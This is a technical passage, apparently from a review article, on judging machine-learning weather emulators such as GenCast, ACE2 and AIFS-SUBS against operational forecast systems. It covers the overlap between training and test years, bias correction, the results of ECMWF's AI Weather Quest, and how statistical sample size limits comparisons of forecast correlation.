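$$f'(y,\tau) = f(y,\tau) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(j,\tau),$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ hindcast years. For example, if the model forecasts 6.2 °C for a winter, its hindcasts averaged 5.5 °C and the observed average was 5.0 °C, the anomaly is +0.7 °C and the corrected forecast is 5.7 °C. For SEAS5, ECMWF made hindcasts for 1981 to 2017 with 25 members each.

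### Matching an emulator with an operational system

Comparing an emulator with SEAS5 or GloSea is fair only if both perform the same task, and their tasks may differ in several ways.

One difference is the start date. Weather centres' hindcasts for a winter forecast may begin on 1 November or earlier. If they begin earlier, an emulator that starts on 1 November has more recent information. In the toy ocean of the previous section, where anomalies keep 90% of their correlation from month to month, starting two weeks earlier lowers the correlation by about 5%. The start date can also favour the physical model. Palma and colleagues gave their network monthly averages, so the latest input to its winter forecast was the October mean, which is centred two weeks before SEAS5's start.

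The choice of years changes the scores of both GenCast and SEAS5. Antonio, Strommen and Christensen scored them on forecasts started from 2004 to 2024 in their 2025 preprint, *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model*, and added the preceding ten years in the published version (2026). In both versions, they used 20 members for each system and persisted sea surface temperature anomalies for GenCast.

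| Correlation, December–February | GenCast, 2004–2024 | SEAS5, 2004–2024 | GenCast, 1994–2024 | SEAS5, 1994–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, tropics | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Temperature, northern extratropics | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Temperature, southern extratropics | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| NAO index | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The northern temperature correlations rose by 0.12 for both systems, so the gap between them stayed at 0.03. Comparing GenCast's score for the longer period with SEAS5's score for the shorter one would have put GenCast clearly ahead. Part of the rise may be due to area weighting, which only the published version reports using. The NAO result was less stable. GenCast's lead shrank from 0.12 to 0.07, and its own correlation went from just statistically significant to not significant. The preprint reported that GenCast was better than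 SEAS5 over the Andes, the Rockies and the Alps, while the published version lists the Andes and the Himalayas.

Ensemble size also affects the comparison. Antonio and colleagues cite an NAO correlation of 0.43 for SEAS5 with all 51 members, more than double what they found with 20, so they describe GenCast and SEAS5 as comparable on the NAO rather than ranking GenCast higher.

Bias correction can favour either the emulator or the benchmark, depending on which years are used to estimate the bias. When the bias is estimated from $n$ hindcast years, a corrected forecast for a new year has an expected squared error $1 + 1/n$ times what it would be if the bias were known exactly. For a forecast of one of the hindcast years, the factor is $1 - 1/n$, because that year was used to estimate the bias. With 20 years the two factors are 1.05 and 0.95. An emulator corrected on the test years themselves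 would therefore have an expected squared error about 10% lower than an equally skilful benchmark corrected on earlier years.

Antonio and colleagues list the lack of a hindcast correction among the limitations of their GenCast study. This probably matters less than it sounds, because all their forecasts started on 1 November and they subtracted each system's own average for each calendar month. With a single start date, that is almost the same as subtracting the average drift at each lead time. They also looked for drift in the monthly NAO and found no difference from ERA5 larger than the spread of the models.

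Coarser grids usually raise correlations because averaging over large cells smooths out local noise. Palma and colleagues scored their network and SEAS5 on 5° cells, about 550 km across at the equator. Cells of this size suit the large-scale patterns of seasonal forecasting but discard any local detail that SEAS5 provides. Using a common grid, as most studies do, only ensures that all models are smoothed equally.

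The choice of verification data can also favour some models over others. An emulator trained on ERA5 learns ERA5's peculiarities, and verification against ERA5 gives it credit for reproducing them. SEAS5 probably shares some of these peculiarities, because ERA5 was made with a version of the same atmospheric model, while GloSea and other systems built on different models probably share fewer. The GenCast preprint compared rainfall with ERA5 and found that, for the El Niño winter of 2015–16, the run with persisted anomalies broadly agreed with it over the tropical Pacific and Indonesia. The published version used an independent satellite and gauge dataset and found that the Pacific pattern differed markedly from the observations and that Indonesia was too dry. The reference period for the anomalies also changed, so the dataset may not be the only cause of the different result.

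### Test years inside the training period

Reanalysis records are short, and developers want to train on as much of them as possible, so most of the years available for hindcasts fall within the emulator's training period. GenCast's training period includes 25 of the 31 winters in the published comparison. Antonio and colleagues count these winters as unseen because GenCast never trained on its own output from months into a run. As a check, they calculated the globally averaged continuous ranked probability score for each start year and found that it did not obviously worsen after 2018.

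The argument is strong for the weather, since a small difference in the starting state soon puts a run on a path absent from the training data, but it is weaker for the ocean. GenCast receives the sea surface temperature at every step, and this changes so slowly that it almost identifies the year. The training data include the winter of 2015–16 as about 240 12-hour steps, all with much the same El Niño pattern and with the winds and pressures that happened to occur that winter. A seasonal run for 2015–16 supplies nearly the same ocean again. If the network has linked that pattern to that winter's circulation, including the part due to chance, it could reproduce some of that circulation in January and score better than it would in a new El Niño winter.

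The yearly check could miss an effect like this. If the score varies between years with a standard deviation $s$, the difference between the averages of 25 seen and 6 unseen winters has a standard error of $s\sqrt{1/25 + 1/6} \approx 0.45s$, so a worsening of less than about $0.9s$ would be hard to distinguish from chance. Some years are also easier to forecast than others, and checking GenCast alone cannot show whether it scored well because a year was easy or because it had memorized that year.

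A physical model scored on the same dates helps with the last problem. Peings, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subseasonal Forecasting and MJO Teleconnections in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, compared two learned models, NeuralGCM and Nvidia's fully learned SFNO-HENS, with ECMWF hindcasts up to six weeks ahead. They used 447 start dates between October and March from 2004 to 2023, assuming that a model's memory of its training data is mostly lost after the second week. Over the North Pacific and western North America, the correlation for 500 hPa height was about 0.5 in week three and 0.2 in week five for all three systems.

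They then repeated the analysis for 2020–2023, which neither learned model had seen. The correlations of the learned models dropped by about 0.1, but so did those of ECMWF's physical model, which suggests these years were harder to forecast. For the Madden-Julian Oscillation, the time for which the correlation stayed above 0.5 did not shrink. It was 31 days over the full period and 32 in the unseen years for NeuralGCM, 31 and 33 for ECMWF's model, and 33 and 34 for SFNO-HENS.

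The results for SFNO-HENS do suggest some benefit from overlap with the training years. In 2020–2023, it was less skilful than the other two systems at lead times of 15 to 30 days. Peings and colleagues also tracked the skill of 25-day forecasts over time, and found that SFNO-HENS's skill dropped noticeably as it entered its unseen years, then recovered towards the end. They attribute this mainly to chance variation, which was large for all three models. The study makes a large effect of overlap unlikely at these lead times, but with only 79 start dates in the four-year unseen period, it cannot exclude a modest one. It also provides little evidence about forecasts for three months ahead, where the ocean matters more.

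Australia's Bureau of Meteorology was more cautious about overlap between training and test periods. In *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction*, De Burgh-Day, Li and colleagues (2026) write that it probably makes the learned models look better than they are. They tested GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model, and FourCastNetV2, which uses the same kind of network as SFNO-HENS, against the Bureau's operational system, ACCESS-S2, for 1981–2018. They then tested the learned models against a newer physical model, GC5, for January 2022 to June 2024, after both training periods had ended.

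| Learned model | Physical system | Start dates | Runs per start, learned and physical | Starts outside the training period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | SEAS5 | 31 (1994–2024) | 20 and 20 | 6 |
| SFNO-HENS | ECMWF hindcasts | 447 (2004–2023) | 58 and 11 | 125 |
| NeuralGCM | ECMWF hindcasts | 447 (2004–2023) | 10 and 11 | 79 |
| GraphCast | ACCESS-S2 | 456 (1981–2018) | 1 and 9 | 0 |
| FourCastNetV2 | ACCESS-S2 | 456 (1981–2018) | 1 and 9 | 36 |
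| GraphCast and FourCastNetV2 | GC5 | 60 (2022–2024) | 1 and 9 | 60 |

Over the 38 years, both learned models were slightly better than ACCESS-S2 in the first week. In weeks three and four they were about as good as a single ACCESS-S2 run, but the mean of its nine runs was better than either learned model. Each learned model made only one run per date, so the single run is the closer match for judging the models, though a forecaster would use the ensemble mean. For temperature in week three, even a single ACCESS-S2 run did better overall than the learned models, including in the eastern equatorial Pacific. De Burgh-Day and colleagues think ACCESS-S2's ocean model probably helped, because the learned models receive no information from below the surface. They also repeated their analyses of the Madden-Julian Oscillation and the winds around Antarctica against a different reanalysis, from the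 US, and got consistent results.

The short test removes the overlap, but its two and a half years contain few Madden-Julian events. They are also too short to estimate each model's own climatology, so de Burgh-Day and colleagues could not correct for drift as they did over the 38 years. They recommend reading the two tests together. Both tests showed surprisingly good skill for models designed for ten-day forecasts, which would be unlikely if the skill over the longer period came mostly from memorization.

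Information about the test years can also enter a learned model through design choices. Navarra and Navarra compare DeepSeasons, a network that predicts monthly average sea surface temperature up to a year ahead, with persistence and with the operational model of CMCC, an Italian climate centre. They tried several sets of input variables, five network widths, five depths and several numbers of past months, and chose the combination with the most skill on the test forecasts. Part of that combination's score is therefore due to luck, and the CMCC model did not benefit from a comparable selection. Their finding that DeepSeasons has similar or better skill than the CMCC model would be stronger if they had chosen the combination using other years.

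### ACE2 against GloSea

Chris Kent and colleagues at the Met Office, who had no part in building ACE2, ran its first seasonal test. They downloaded the ERA5-trained version, and Bretherton says they got it running without help from Ai2. They later invited ACE2's lead author, Oliver Watt-Meyer, to join the paper. For each of the 23 winters from 1993/94 to 2015/16, they started forecasts around 1 November, held the sea surface temperature and sea ice anomalies fixed, and averaged the results over December to February. Their ensemble combined runs from slightly different start times.

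The Met Office reports that ACE2's correlation for the NAO was just under 0.5, within the range of 0.3 to 0.6 that is typical of physical models. ACE2's skill was highest in much the same regions as GloSea's. The Met Office calls ACE2's performance "comparable (though lower)" and says that it did not in general outperform the physical method. Bretherton, writing for Ai2, also calls the skill comparable and adds that ACE2 needed about a thousandth of the computing. Both descriptions fit the evidence, but Bretherton does not mention that GloSea was ahead.

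The fixed ocean put ACE2 at a disadvantage, since GloSea forecasts how the ocean will change. However, ACE2 may have benefited from overlap between its training data and the test period. According to Bretherton, it was trained on ERA5 data from 1940 to 2020, which covers all 23 winters, and his account lists no years that Ai2 withheld. The comparison shows that an atmospheric emulator with a crude ocean assumption can come close to a leading operational system over a past period, but the size of any benefit from overlap is unknown.

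ACE2's NAO result is not directly comparable with GenCast's. For 1994–2016 and 20 members, Antonio and colleagues quote a correlation of 0.42 for ACE2 and find 0.35 for GenCast with persisted anomalies. They suggest that ACE2 may benefit from sea ice information, which GenCast lacks. But GenCast's correlation was 0.37 for 2004–2024 and 0.27 for 1994–2024, so the gap of 0.07 between the two models could easily have come from the choice of winters or from the small ensembles.

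### When the operational system is a weak benchmark

Palma and colleagues avoided the overlap problem by training on simulations instead of observations. Their network takes monthly averages of five variables over the preceding six months and predicts the next season's average temperature and rainfall directly, without simulating the weather in between. They trained it on 100 simulations from five configurations of four physical climate models, each covering 1880 to 2080, for a total of about 20,000 simulated years. They tested it on ERA5 for 2001–2021. The simulated El Niños and cold winters are not those of any real year, so the network could not have memorised the test period. However, it may have learned the climate models' faults, including poorly simulated links between the tropical oceans and distant weather.

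Palma and colleagues model the warming trend with a statistical curve, and their network predicts only the departures from it. They fitted the curve for each forecast using only earlier years, to avoid using information from the future. They scored the forecasts against a 1981–2000 climatology and 25 members of SEAS5, and they count a gain as real only where the network beats both.

Their double condition guards against a benchmark that is worse than climatology. On the same cases, let $S_c$ be the network's skill against climatology and $S_o$ its skill against the operational system. The skill of the operational system against climatology is then

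$$S = 1 - \frac{1 - S_c}{1 - S_o}.$$

If a model's skill against an operational system is larger than its skill against climatology, the operational system does worse than climatology. For example, if a network has a skill of 0.15 against the operational system but only 0.05 against climatology, the operational system's own skill against climatology is about −0.12, and climatology's error is about 10% lower than the system's.

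A leading physical model can end up in that position despite having real information. For a forecast with correlation $r$, relative amplitude $s$ and remaining bias $b$ in units of the observed standard deviation, the earlier formula for squared error becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\sigma^2} = 1 - 2rs + s^2 + b^2.$$

SEAS5's average correlation for northern winter temperature in the GenCast study was 0.40. With that correlation, ideal amplitude and no bias, its mean squared error would be 0.84 times that of climatology. With the same correlation, the ratio would rise to 1.09, worse than climatology, if the forecast anomalies had 90% of the observed amplitude, or if they had ideal amplitude but a remaining bias of half a standard deviation. An emulator could beat either of these flawed forecasts just by learning to predict small anomalies where little is predictable.

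Some developers aim for that behaviour. In *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables*, Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues (2026) required GEM-2, a model from the company Salient that forecasts up to 126 days ahead, to converge towards climatology at long lead times. This is desirable because forecasts that fade to climatology do little harm when there is no predictable signal. But for the same reason, a model may beat an uncorrected ensemble at three months only because it doesn't forecast large, wrong anomalies.

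Palma and colleagues found that SEAS5 was better than their network in equatorial latitudes and over most of the ocean. For temperature, the network beat both SEAS5 and climatology in parts of the United States, northwest Africa and the Arctic, and in scattered places elsewhere in Africa and South America. For rainfall, it beat both in few areas, mostly small parts of Europe, Eurasia, the United States and South America. They judge SEAS5's temperature forecasts for Europe to be poor, so beating SEAS5 there would mean little on its own. In some seasons, however, the network also beat climatology, for instance over much of the central and western Mediterranean in autumn and winter.

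### How far operational systems have improved

Operational systems also change, so an emulator's result depends on the age of its benchmark. ACCESS-S2, for example, uses the second generation of a Met Office model whose fifth generation, GC5, was available for the Bureau's shorter test. If newer systems are much better, matching an older one is weaker evidence of an emulator's skill.

O'Reilly, MacLeod and colleagues measured improvements in seasonal forecasts from ECMWF, the Met Office and Météo-France (*Evaluating seasonal forecast improvements over the past two decades*, 2026). They grouped the centres' systems into three eras, named after the European projects that collected their forecasts. The oldest era covers DEMETER and ENSEMBLES, the middle one covers EUROSIP, and the newest covers the Copernicus Climate Change Service, which has combined the three centres' forecasts since 2018.

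The hindcasts covered different years, with only six (1996 to 2001) common to all of them, and had different numbers of members. O'Reilly and colleagues therefore compared the systems in pairs. For each pair they kept only the common years and drew random subsets of equal size from both ensembles, repeating the draw 10,000 times. The matching mattered most for the oldest systems. Their ensembles are small, and many of their hindcasts start in the 1960s, when winters seem to have been harder to predict, partly because El Niño was weaker. Without matched years and ensemble sizes, the newer systems look more improved than they are.

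For winter, the newest systems forecast the large-scale circulation of the northern extratropics clearly better than systems from the middle and oldest eras, which were about equal. The strongest gain was in the Pacific–North American pattern, the main winter arrangement of high and low pressure from the North Pacific across North America. O'Reilly and colleagues trace much of this gain to better forecasts of tropical sea temperatures and a more realistic effect of El Niño on the pattern. Correlations for the Niño 3.4 index rose only slightly, because they were already very high.

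Forecasts of the NAO improved far less. The newest systems are modestly better than those of the middle era, but not substantially better than the oldest, and skill remains low in most of them. A version of GloSea5 is the exception, which makes GloSea a harder benchmark for the NAO than most other systems. Sea temperature forecasts over much of the extratropical North Atlantic have become worse since the oldest era. A likely cause is how the newer, finer ocean models are initialized from observations. Antonio and colleagues mention a related weakness in SEAS5 when noting GenCast's slight advantage in the northwest Atlantic. In summer, the systems have not consistently improved outside the tropics.

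O'Reilly and colleagues checked these findings on ECMWF's systems alone, which have larger ensembles and a longer common period, 1981 to 2005. They found the same broad pattern, and also that part of the progress reported for modern systems comes from their larger ensembles. An emulator that matches a current system on the winter NAO may therefore be doing little better than a system from twenty years ago. Matching a current system on the Pacific–North American pattern or on tropical temperatures would be a considerably stronger result.

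## Forecasts scored in real time

The comparisons with operational systems so far all used hindcasts, so the outcomes were known before anyone ran the models. Submitting forecasts before the event avoids two problems. The model can't have trained on the target weeks, and nobody can try several sets of inputs and keep the one that scores best on those weeks, as Navarra and Navarra did with DeepSeasons. If an organiser collects the forecasts in advance, the bad ones also stay on record, whereas researchers running a hindcast study choose which model versions to write about.

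Real-time evidence on seasonal forecasts accumulates slowly because there is only one winter a year. Repeating the GenCast study's 31 winters in real time would take until 2057. Weekly forecasts give 52 outcomes a year, although neighbouring weeks share the same El Niño and are not independent tests. Most real-time evidence on learned models therefore concerns sub-seasonal forecasts, roughly two to six weeks ahead.

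Such evidence applies only partly to a whole season. At a range of weeks, the ocean and land still have little influence, according to *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), ECMWF's announcement of a new learned model. Skill depends largely on the Madden-Julian Oscillation and on sudden stratospheric warmings, in which the strong winter winds high above the Arctic break down. An emulator could therefore forecast well at four weeks and still handle the ocean badly over four months.

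### How the AI Weather Quest works

ECMWF has run a public contest of this kind, the AI Weather Quest, since August 2025. Every Thursday, teams start forecasts for days 19 to 25 (week 3) and days 26 to 32 (week 4). The first forecasts, dated 14 August, covered 1–7 September and 8–14 September. Each team may enter up to three models, which may forecast average temperature near the ground, average sea level pressure and total precipitation on a global 1.5° grid.

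For each grid point, a team gives the probabilities of five classes, each covering a fifth of past weeks. ECMWF sets the class boundaries from 20 years of ERA5, using five dates around the target date in each year. It checks the forecasts against the first release of ERA5 for the target week. Temperature and precipitation count only over land. The scores appear on day 37, a Friday.

The contest uses a five-class form of the ranked probability skill score, which ECMWF's *Evaluation System* defines. For one grid point and week, let $Y_k$ be the forecast probability of the lowest $k$ classes together. Let $O_k$ be 1 if the observed value fell into one of those classes and 0 if it did not, and let $P_k = 0.2k$ be the climatological probability. Over all weeks $t$ and grid points $l$, weighted by area, the score is

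$$\mathrm{RPSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{t,l}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(Y_k - O_k)^2}{\sum_{t,l}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(P_k - O_k)^2}.$$

Suppose a team gives the five temperature classes probabilities of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%, from coldest to warmest. If the week falls in the warmest class, the forecast's error is 0.77 and climatology's is 1.20, which gives a skill of 0.36. If it falls in the coldest, the forecast's error is 1.77 and the skill is −0.47. Even if the stated probabilities are exactly right, so that a very warm week is three times as likely as a very cold one, the skill over many such weeks is only 0.08. Most scores in the Quest are about this size.

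The warming trend also adds to skill against this 20-year climatology. If average temperature at some place has risen since those years by 0.15 standard deviations of its weekly values, a forecast that shifts the climatology by this amount and uses no other information has a skill of about 0.01. If the rise is half a standard deviation, the skill is about 0.13. A rise that large is more plausible in the tropics, where temperature varies little from week to week. Beating a physical benchmark is better evidence of skill on temperature than beating climatology, because the benchmark also includes the warming.

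ECMWF scores the forecasts of several weather centres' physical models, without ranking them, to provide benchmarks. The main benchmarks are its own Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) and the average of six physical models.

The rules leave some room for luck. A team must enter the same model every week to receive a score for a 13-week period, but its rank depends on its best-scoring model. If a team entered three equally good models whose scores differed only by independent chance, the best score would on average be 0.85 standard deviations above their expected score. Models from one team are usually similar, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

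### Results of the first year

*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports 42 teams and 74 models across the first two periods. In each period, fewer than half of the teams submitted all three variables every week, as an overall score required. The table combines the paper's results with the spring results from ECMWF's *March-May Awards Webinar* (2026).

| Period | Teams taking part | Teams with an overall score | Above climatology, week 3 | Above climatology, week 4 | Best model |
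|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–November 2025 | 35 | 13 | 5 | 5 | MicroDuet |
| December 2025–February 2026 | 37 | 18 | 7 | 7 | MicroDuet |
| March–May 2026 | 37 | 18 | 11 | 10 | FengshunHybrid |

MicroDuet comes from MicroEnsemble, a team of researchers from Microsoft and several universities. FengshunHybrid comes from CMAandFDU, a joint team of the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University. In the fourth period, June to August 2026, another CMAandFDU model, FengshunAdjust, led when its developers wrote their abstract for the closing webinar (WMO, 2026). More than 45 teams had taken part by the summer (ECMWF, 2026).

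The number of teams scoring above climatology could have risen because the models improved or because the weather became easier to predict. ECMWF checked the scores of models that had entered throughout, the IFS and AIFSgaia, one of its learned models. Neither showed an upward trend, so ECMWF attributed the rise to model development.

ECMWF's later *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) reports that much of the growth in the number of models with positive skill came from new entries. Among models that had entered at least 80% of the weeks, the number with positive skill stayed fairly stable, so the year gives little evidence that individual systems steadily improved. The analysis also links weeks of strong skill to the current El Niño and to heatwaves outside the tropics, which is a reason not to compare raw scores from different periods.

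Talib and colleagues compared machine learning with physical modelling by testing the weekly scores of the best model of each type against the IFS over the first two periods. MicroDuet was significantly better than the IFS for all three variables at both lead times. The best purely data-driven model, ECMWF's AIFShera, and the best hybrid, FengshunHybrid, showed few significant gains except for precipitation.

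The precipitation result is weaker evidence for these models than it seems, because the benchmark was weak. In the winter period, Lu Peng of the Jiangsu Climate Center in China, competing alone as team LP, showed this by finishing second for week 3 and third for week 4 with ECMWF's physical forecasts, without training a model. ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* gives the scores.

| Skill against climatology, winter 2025/26 | IFS, week 3 | LP, week 3 | IFS, week 4 | LP, week 4 |
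|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.062 | 0.089 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| Sea level pressure | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Precipitation | 0.013 | 0.065 | −0.005 | 0.046 |

LP blended two sets of probabilities. One used class boundaries from the physical model's own hindcasts. The other used boundaries from ERA5 and corrected the forecast by subtracting its average error over the previous three or four weeks. LP skipped this correction for precipitation, so its gain there came only from the ERA5 boundaries and the blending. Precipitation accounts for about three quarters of LP's lead over the IFS in week 3 and nearly all of it in week 4. A data-driven model that beat the IFS on precipitation that winter had beaten a forecast that was scarcely better than climatology and could be greatly improved without machine learning.

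On the other hand, the data-driven models may have scored lower than they would have in a hindcast, because ERA5 comes out several days late. A hindcast starts from the ERA5 state of its starting day, which a real-time forecaster would not yet have. ECMWF's *CMAandFDU*, a page of the team's answers to a questionnaire, puts the delay at six days and says that it made FengshunAdjust's real-time forecasts worse. With that delay, a forecast for days 19 to 25 reaches 25 to 31 days beyond the latest data, which is almost week 4. In the table, the temperature skill of the IFS falls by about 40% from week 3 to week 4. The delay could therefore explain some of the data-driven models' shortfall, and a weather centre with its own current analyses could avoid it.

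### Corrected physical forecasts

MicroDuet corrects ECMWF's physical forecasts in two ways rather than emulating the atmosphere. The first, PoET, is a neural network that takes 85 variables from the physical ensemble as input and adjusts the members. The MicroEnsemble team trained it on hindcasts with ten members and runs it on the 100-member operational forecast. The probability of a class is the share of adjusted members that fall into it. The second, probabilistic bias correction, learns from past forecasts and recent observations how to change the probabilities at each place and lead time.

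The size of MicroDuet's advantage depends on which version of ECMWF's forecast it is compared with. In the team's test of PoET on forecasts for 2024, included in ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* (2025), PoET had a skill of 0.189 for week 3 temperature, compared with −0.076 for the raw physical forecast. For precipitation, the scores were 0.040 and 0.031. Much of the temperature gain is probably ordinary bias correction. MicroEnsemble's *AI Weather Quest* describes a doubling of skill over ECMWF's forecast with the usual correction applied. That is still a large gain, and the model kept its lead in the contest through 26 weeks of forecasts that nobody could have tuned on.

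Other teams reached high ranks the same way. FengshunHybrid averages the probabilities of three data-driven models with those of four physical ones, from ECMWF, Canada, the United States and China. The CLINT team reached the top five, according to its abstract for WMO, "without the AI it set out to build", by correcting ECMWF's ensemble and adding forecasts from earlier start dates. The team added its neural network only in the last two weeks.

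Stony Brook University's SBUHybrid team uses less of the physical forecast. Its linear model estimates rain from recent observations and ECMWF's forecast of the large-scale circulation and the Madden-Julian Oscillation, but not from ECMWF's own rain forecast. The team trained it on 100 simulations of 1950–2022 by the physical climate model CESM2, about 7,300 simulated years. Rain in a given week depends on how individual storms happen to develop within the large-scale flow. The team thinks the method works well for rain because thousands of simulated years contain many more examples of storm development than a 100-member forecast ensemble.

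The success of the corrected forecasts shows that physical forecasts contain errors regular enough for a program to learn, and that removing them greatly improves forecasts three to four weeks ahead. It does not show that AI beats physical models in general. MicroDuet depends on ECMWF's physical ensemble, so it offers none of the computational savings that make emulators attractive. Its main value for evaluating emulators is as a harder benchmark, because an emulator that matches the ordinary IFS forecast may still be much less accurate than the IFS forecast after a learned correction.

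But the same correction can be applied to an emulator. In its WMO abstract, MicroEnsemble reports that probabilistic bias correction doubled the modest sub-seasonal skill of ECMWF's learned Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). Comparing a corrected physical forecast with an uncorrected emulator therefore mixes the effect of the correction with the quality of the underlying model. To separate the two, evaluators would need to score both the physical model and the emulator with and without the correction.

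The results of CMAandFDU suggest that the advantage of physical input varies. In autumn 2025 its hybrid was better for week 3, but FengshunAdjust, which uses no physical forecast, was better for week 4. FengshunAdjust also led the contest during the summer of 2026, several months after Talib and colleagues had concluded that data-driven systems still needed development. ECMWF's study of the East African rainy season of March to May 2026 similarly found that corrected and hybrid forecasts did best during the unusually wet start, while data-driven ones did better in mid-season. The study covers only one region and one season, and all the forecasts had low skill between 20 April and 11 May, when rainfall was close to normal and there was little to predict.

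ECMWF has made the contest permanent. After a bridge period from September to November 2026, teams can also forecast the number of days with tropical storms and the phase of the Madden-Julian Oscillation, which describes where its rain is. The leaderboards will show scores by region and label each model as data-driven, post-processing or hybrid, so readers will no longer have to look up which entries need a physical forecast. ECMWF also plans to add the average of several data-driven models as a benchmark this winter.

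### AIFS-SUBS

On 4 December 2026 ECMWF announced that it had started running AIFS-SUBS, its first learned model for the sub-seasonal range, experimentally in real time. The model is adapted from the ensemble version of AIFS that ECMWF uses for medium-range forecasts. It steps forward 24 hours at a time, so a six-week forecast takes 42 steps instead of 168 six-hour ones, which reduces the build-up of errors. Its grid is coarser, about 1° instead of 0.25°, but it has more levels in the stratosphere to represent sudden warmings there and their effects on the weather below. It also forecasts the heat radiation that leaves the top of the atmosphere. High thunderclouds are cold and emit little, so this radiation shows where the tropical thunderstorms of the Madden-Julian Oscillation are.

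ECMWF trained AIFS-SUBS on ERA5 from 1979 to 2015, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of ERA5 and its own operational analyses from 2015 to 2024. It held out 2007 to 2011 for testing because subseasonal skill comes largely from events that happen only a few times a year, and a single test year would contain too few of them.

Holding out whole years avoids the training overlap that complicates the GenCast and ACE2 results, but developers can still choose among model versions by their scores on those years. The training years also come both before and after the held-out years, so the model had seen climates slightly cooler and slightly warmer than those it was tested on.

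AIFS-SUBS matched the probabilistic skill of the IFS ensemble from week 2 to week 6, with much smaller systematic errors. Its forecasts of the Madden-Julian Oscillation stayed skilful for about eight days longer than those of the IFS, though this figure covers only the part of the forecasters' index that measures tropical convection. In a forecast started on 19 January 2010, within the held-out years, the IFS let the oscillation fade too quickly, while AIFS-SUBS kept its strength and followed its observed path more closely. Peings and colleagues scored forecasts of the oscillation from other learned models and found ECMWF's model about level with NeuralGCM.

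ECMWF also reports that in real-time forecasts since July 2025, AIFS-SUBS predicted precipitation about four weeks ahead about as well as the IFS did. This agrees with the result for the held-out years, but the IFS scored near zero on precipitation in the Quest last winter. Matching the IFS on temperature and pressure would be stronger evidence of skill, but the Quest's rankings suggest that a corrected IFS would still be ahead on both.

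The announcement's other real-time example is the sudden stratospheric warming of 10 November 2026, which 45 members of the AIFS-SUBS ensemble predicted 17 days ahead. One successful forecast is weak evidence without a count of the warmings the model predicted that did not happen. ECMWF did find that the model produces such warmings about as often as they occur in reality, which is somewhat reassuring.

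ECMWF published one forecast, started on 29 November, before its outcome was known. In it, a mild Christmas week is more likely than usual for most of Europe, with temperatures about 1 °C above normal from 21 to 28 December. A cold week would not prove the forecast wrong, because the forecast is only a probability.

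## How the number of years and ensemble members limits a comparison

Most of the seasonal comparisons described so far use 20 to 40 winters, and several use 20 ensemble members per winter. A correlation computed from so few cases depends on which winters fell in the test period and on the random weather the ensemble produced, and both effects are large enough to reverse a ranking.

### The uncertainty of one correlation

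A correlation $r$ computed over $Y$ independent years estimates the correlation that the system would reach over an endless series of similar years. Its error is lopsided, because no correlation can exceed 1. Fisher's transformation removes most of this asymmetry:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

The error of $z$ is roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{Y-3}$. To get a 95% interval, an evaluator takes $z$ plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations and converts both ends back into correlations.

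The Met Office reports that ACE2's correlation for the NAO is just under 0.5 over 23 winters. For $r = 0.47$, $z$ is 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.07 to 0.74. ACE2 probably has some skill for the NAO, but its forecasts could explain anything from under 1% to about 55% of the variance between winters.

A far larger ensemble leaves the interval almost as wide. *Seasonal predictions of the Winter North Atlantic oscillation* reports a correlation of 0.44 from several sets of Met Office GloSea hindcasts, pooled into 132 members for each of 23 winters. The 95% interval was 0.06 to 0.74, estimated by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing 23 winters at random from the record, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the correlation each time. Fisher's formula gave a similar interval of 0.03 to 0.72.

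Only more years narrow the interval substantially. For a measured correlation of 0.4, Fisher's formula gives these values:

| Independent years | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 23 | −0.01 to 0.70 |
| 31 | 0.05 to 0.66 |
| 40 | 0.10 to 0.63 |
| 86 | 0.21 to 0.56 |

Successive winters of the NAO are nearly independent, but successive days in the ocean are strongly correlated. If forecast and observed anomalies both have a correlation of $\rho$ from one case to the next, $Y$ cases provide about as much information as $Y(1-\rho^2)/(1+\rho^2)$ independent ones. With the 30-day decay time that fitted sea temperature best in the HClimRep-Ocean experiment, $\rho$ is 0.97 from day to day. The experiment's 329 daily starts therefore provide about as much information as eleven independent cases at any one place, although averaging over the globe adds information from other places.

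### Testing two forecasts as a pair

Suppose that one system has a correlation of 0.4 and another 0.5. If the two estimates are independent, for instance because they come from different sets of winters, the difference between their $z$ values has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(Y-3)}$. The $z$ values are 0.424 and 0.549, so the difference is significant at the 5% level only if

$$0.126 \ge 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2}{Y-3}},$$

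which requires about 490 years. Even then, if 0.4 and 0.5 were the true values, a test would detect the difference only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,000 years.

Two forecasts of the same winters need fewer years, because they share much of their luck. In a winter when the weather departs from anything the ocean favoured, both forecasts miss and both correlations fall, but the gap between them changes little. Siegert, Bellprat and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Improvements in Forecast Correlation Skill*, recommend a test that allows for this. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the two systems' correlations with the observations and $r_{AB}$ the correlation between the two forecasts. The test statistic is

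$$T = (r_B - r_A)\sqrt{\frac{(Y-1)(1+r_{AB})}{2\,\frac{Y-1}{Y-3}\,R + \frac{1}{4}(r_A+r_B)^2(1-r_{AB})^3}},$$

$$R = 1 - r_A^2 - r_B^2 - r_{AB}^2 + 2\,r_A r_B r_{AB}.$$

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $T$ must exceed about 2. With correlations of 0.4 and 0.5, this takes about 290 years if the forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, 120 years if it is 0.8, and 32 years if it is 0.95.

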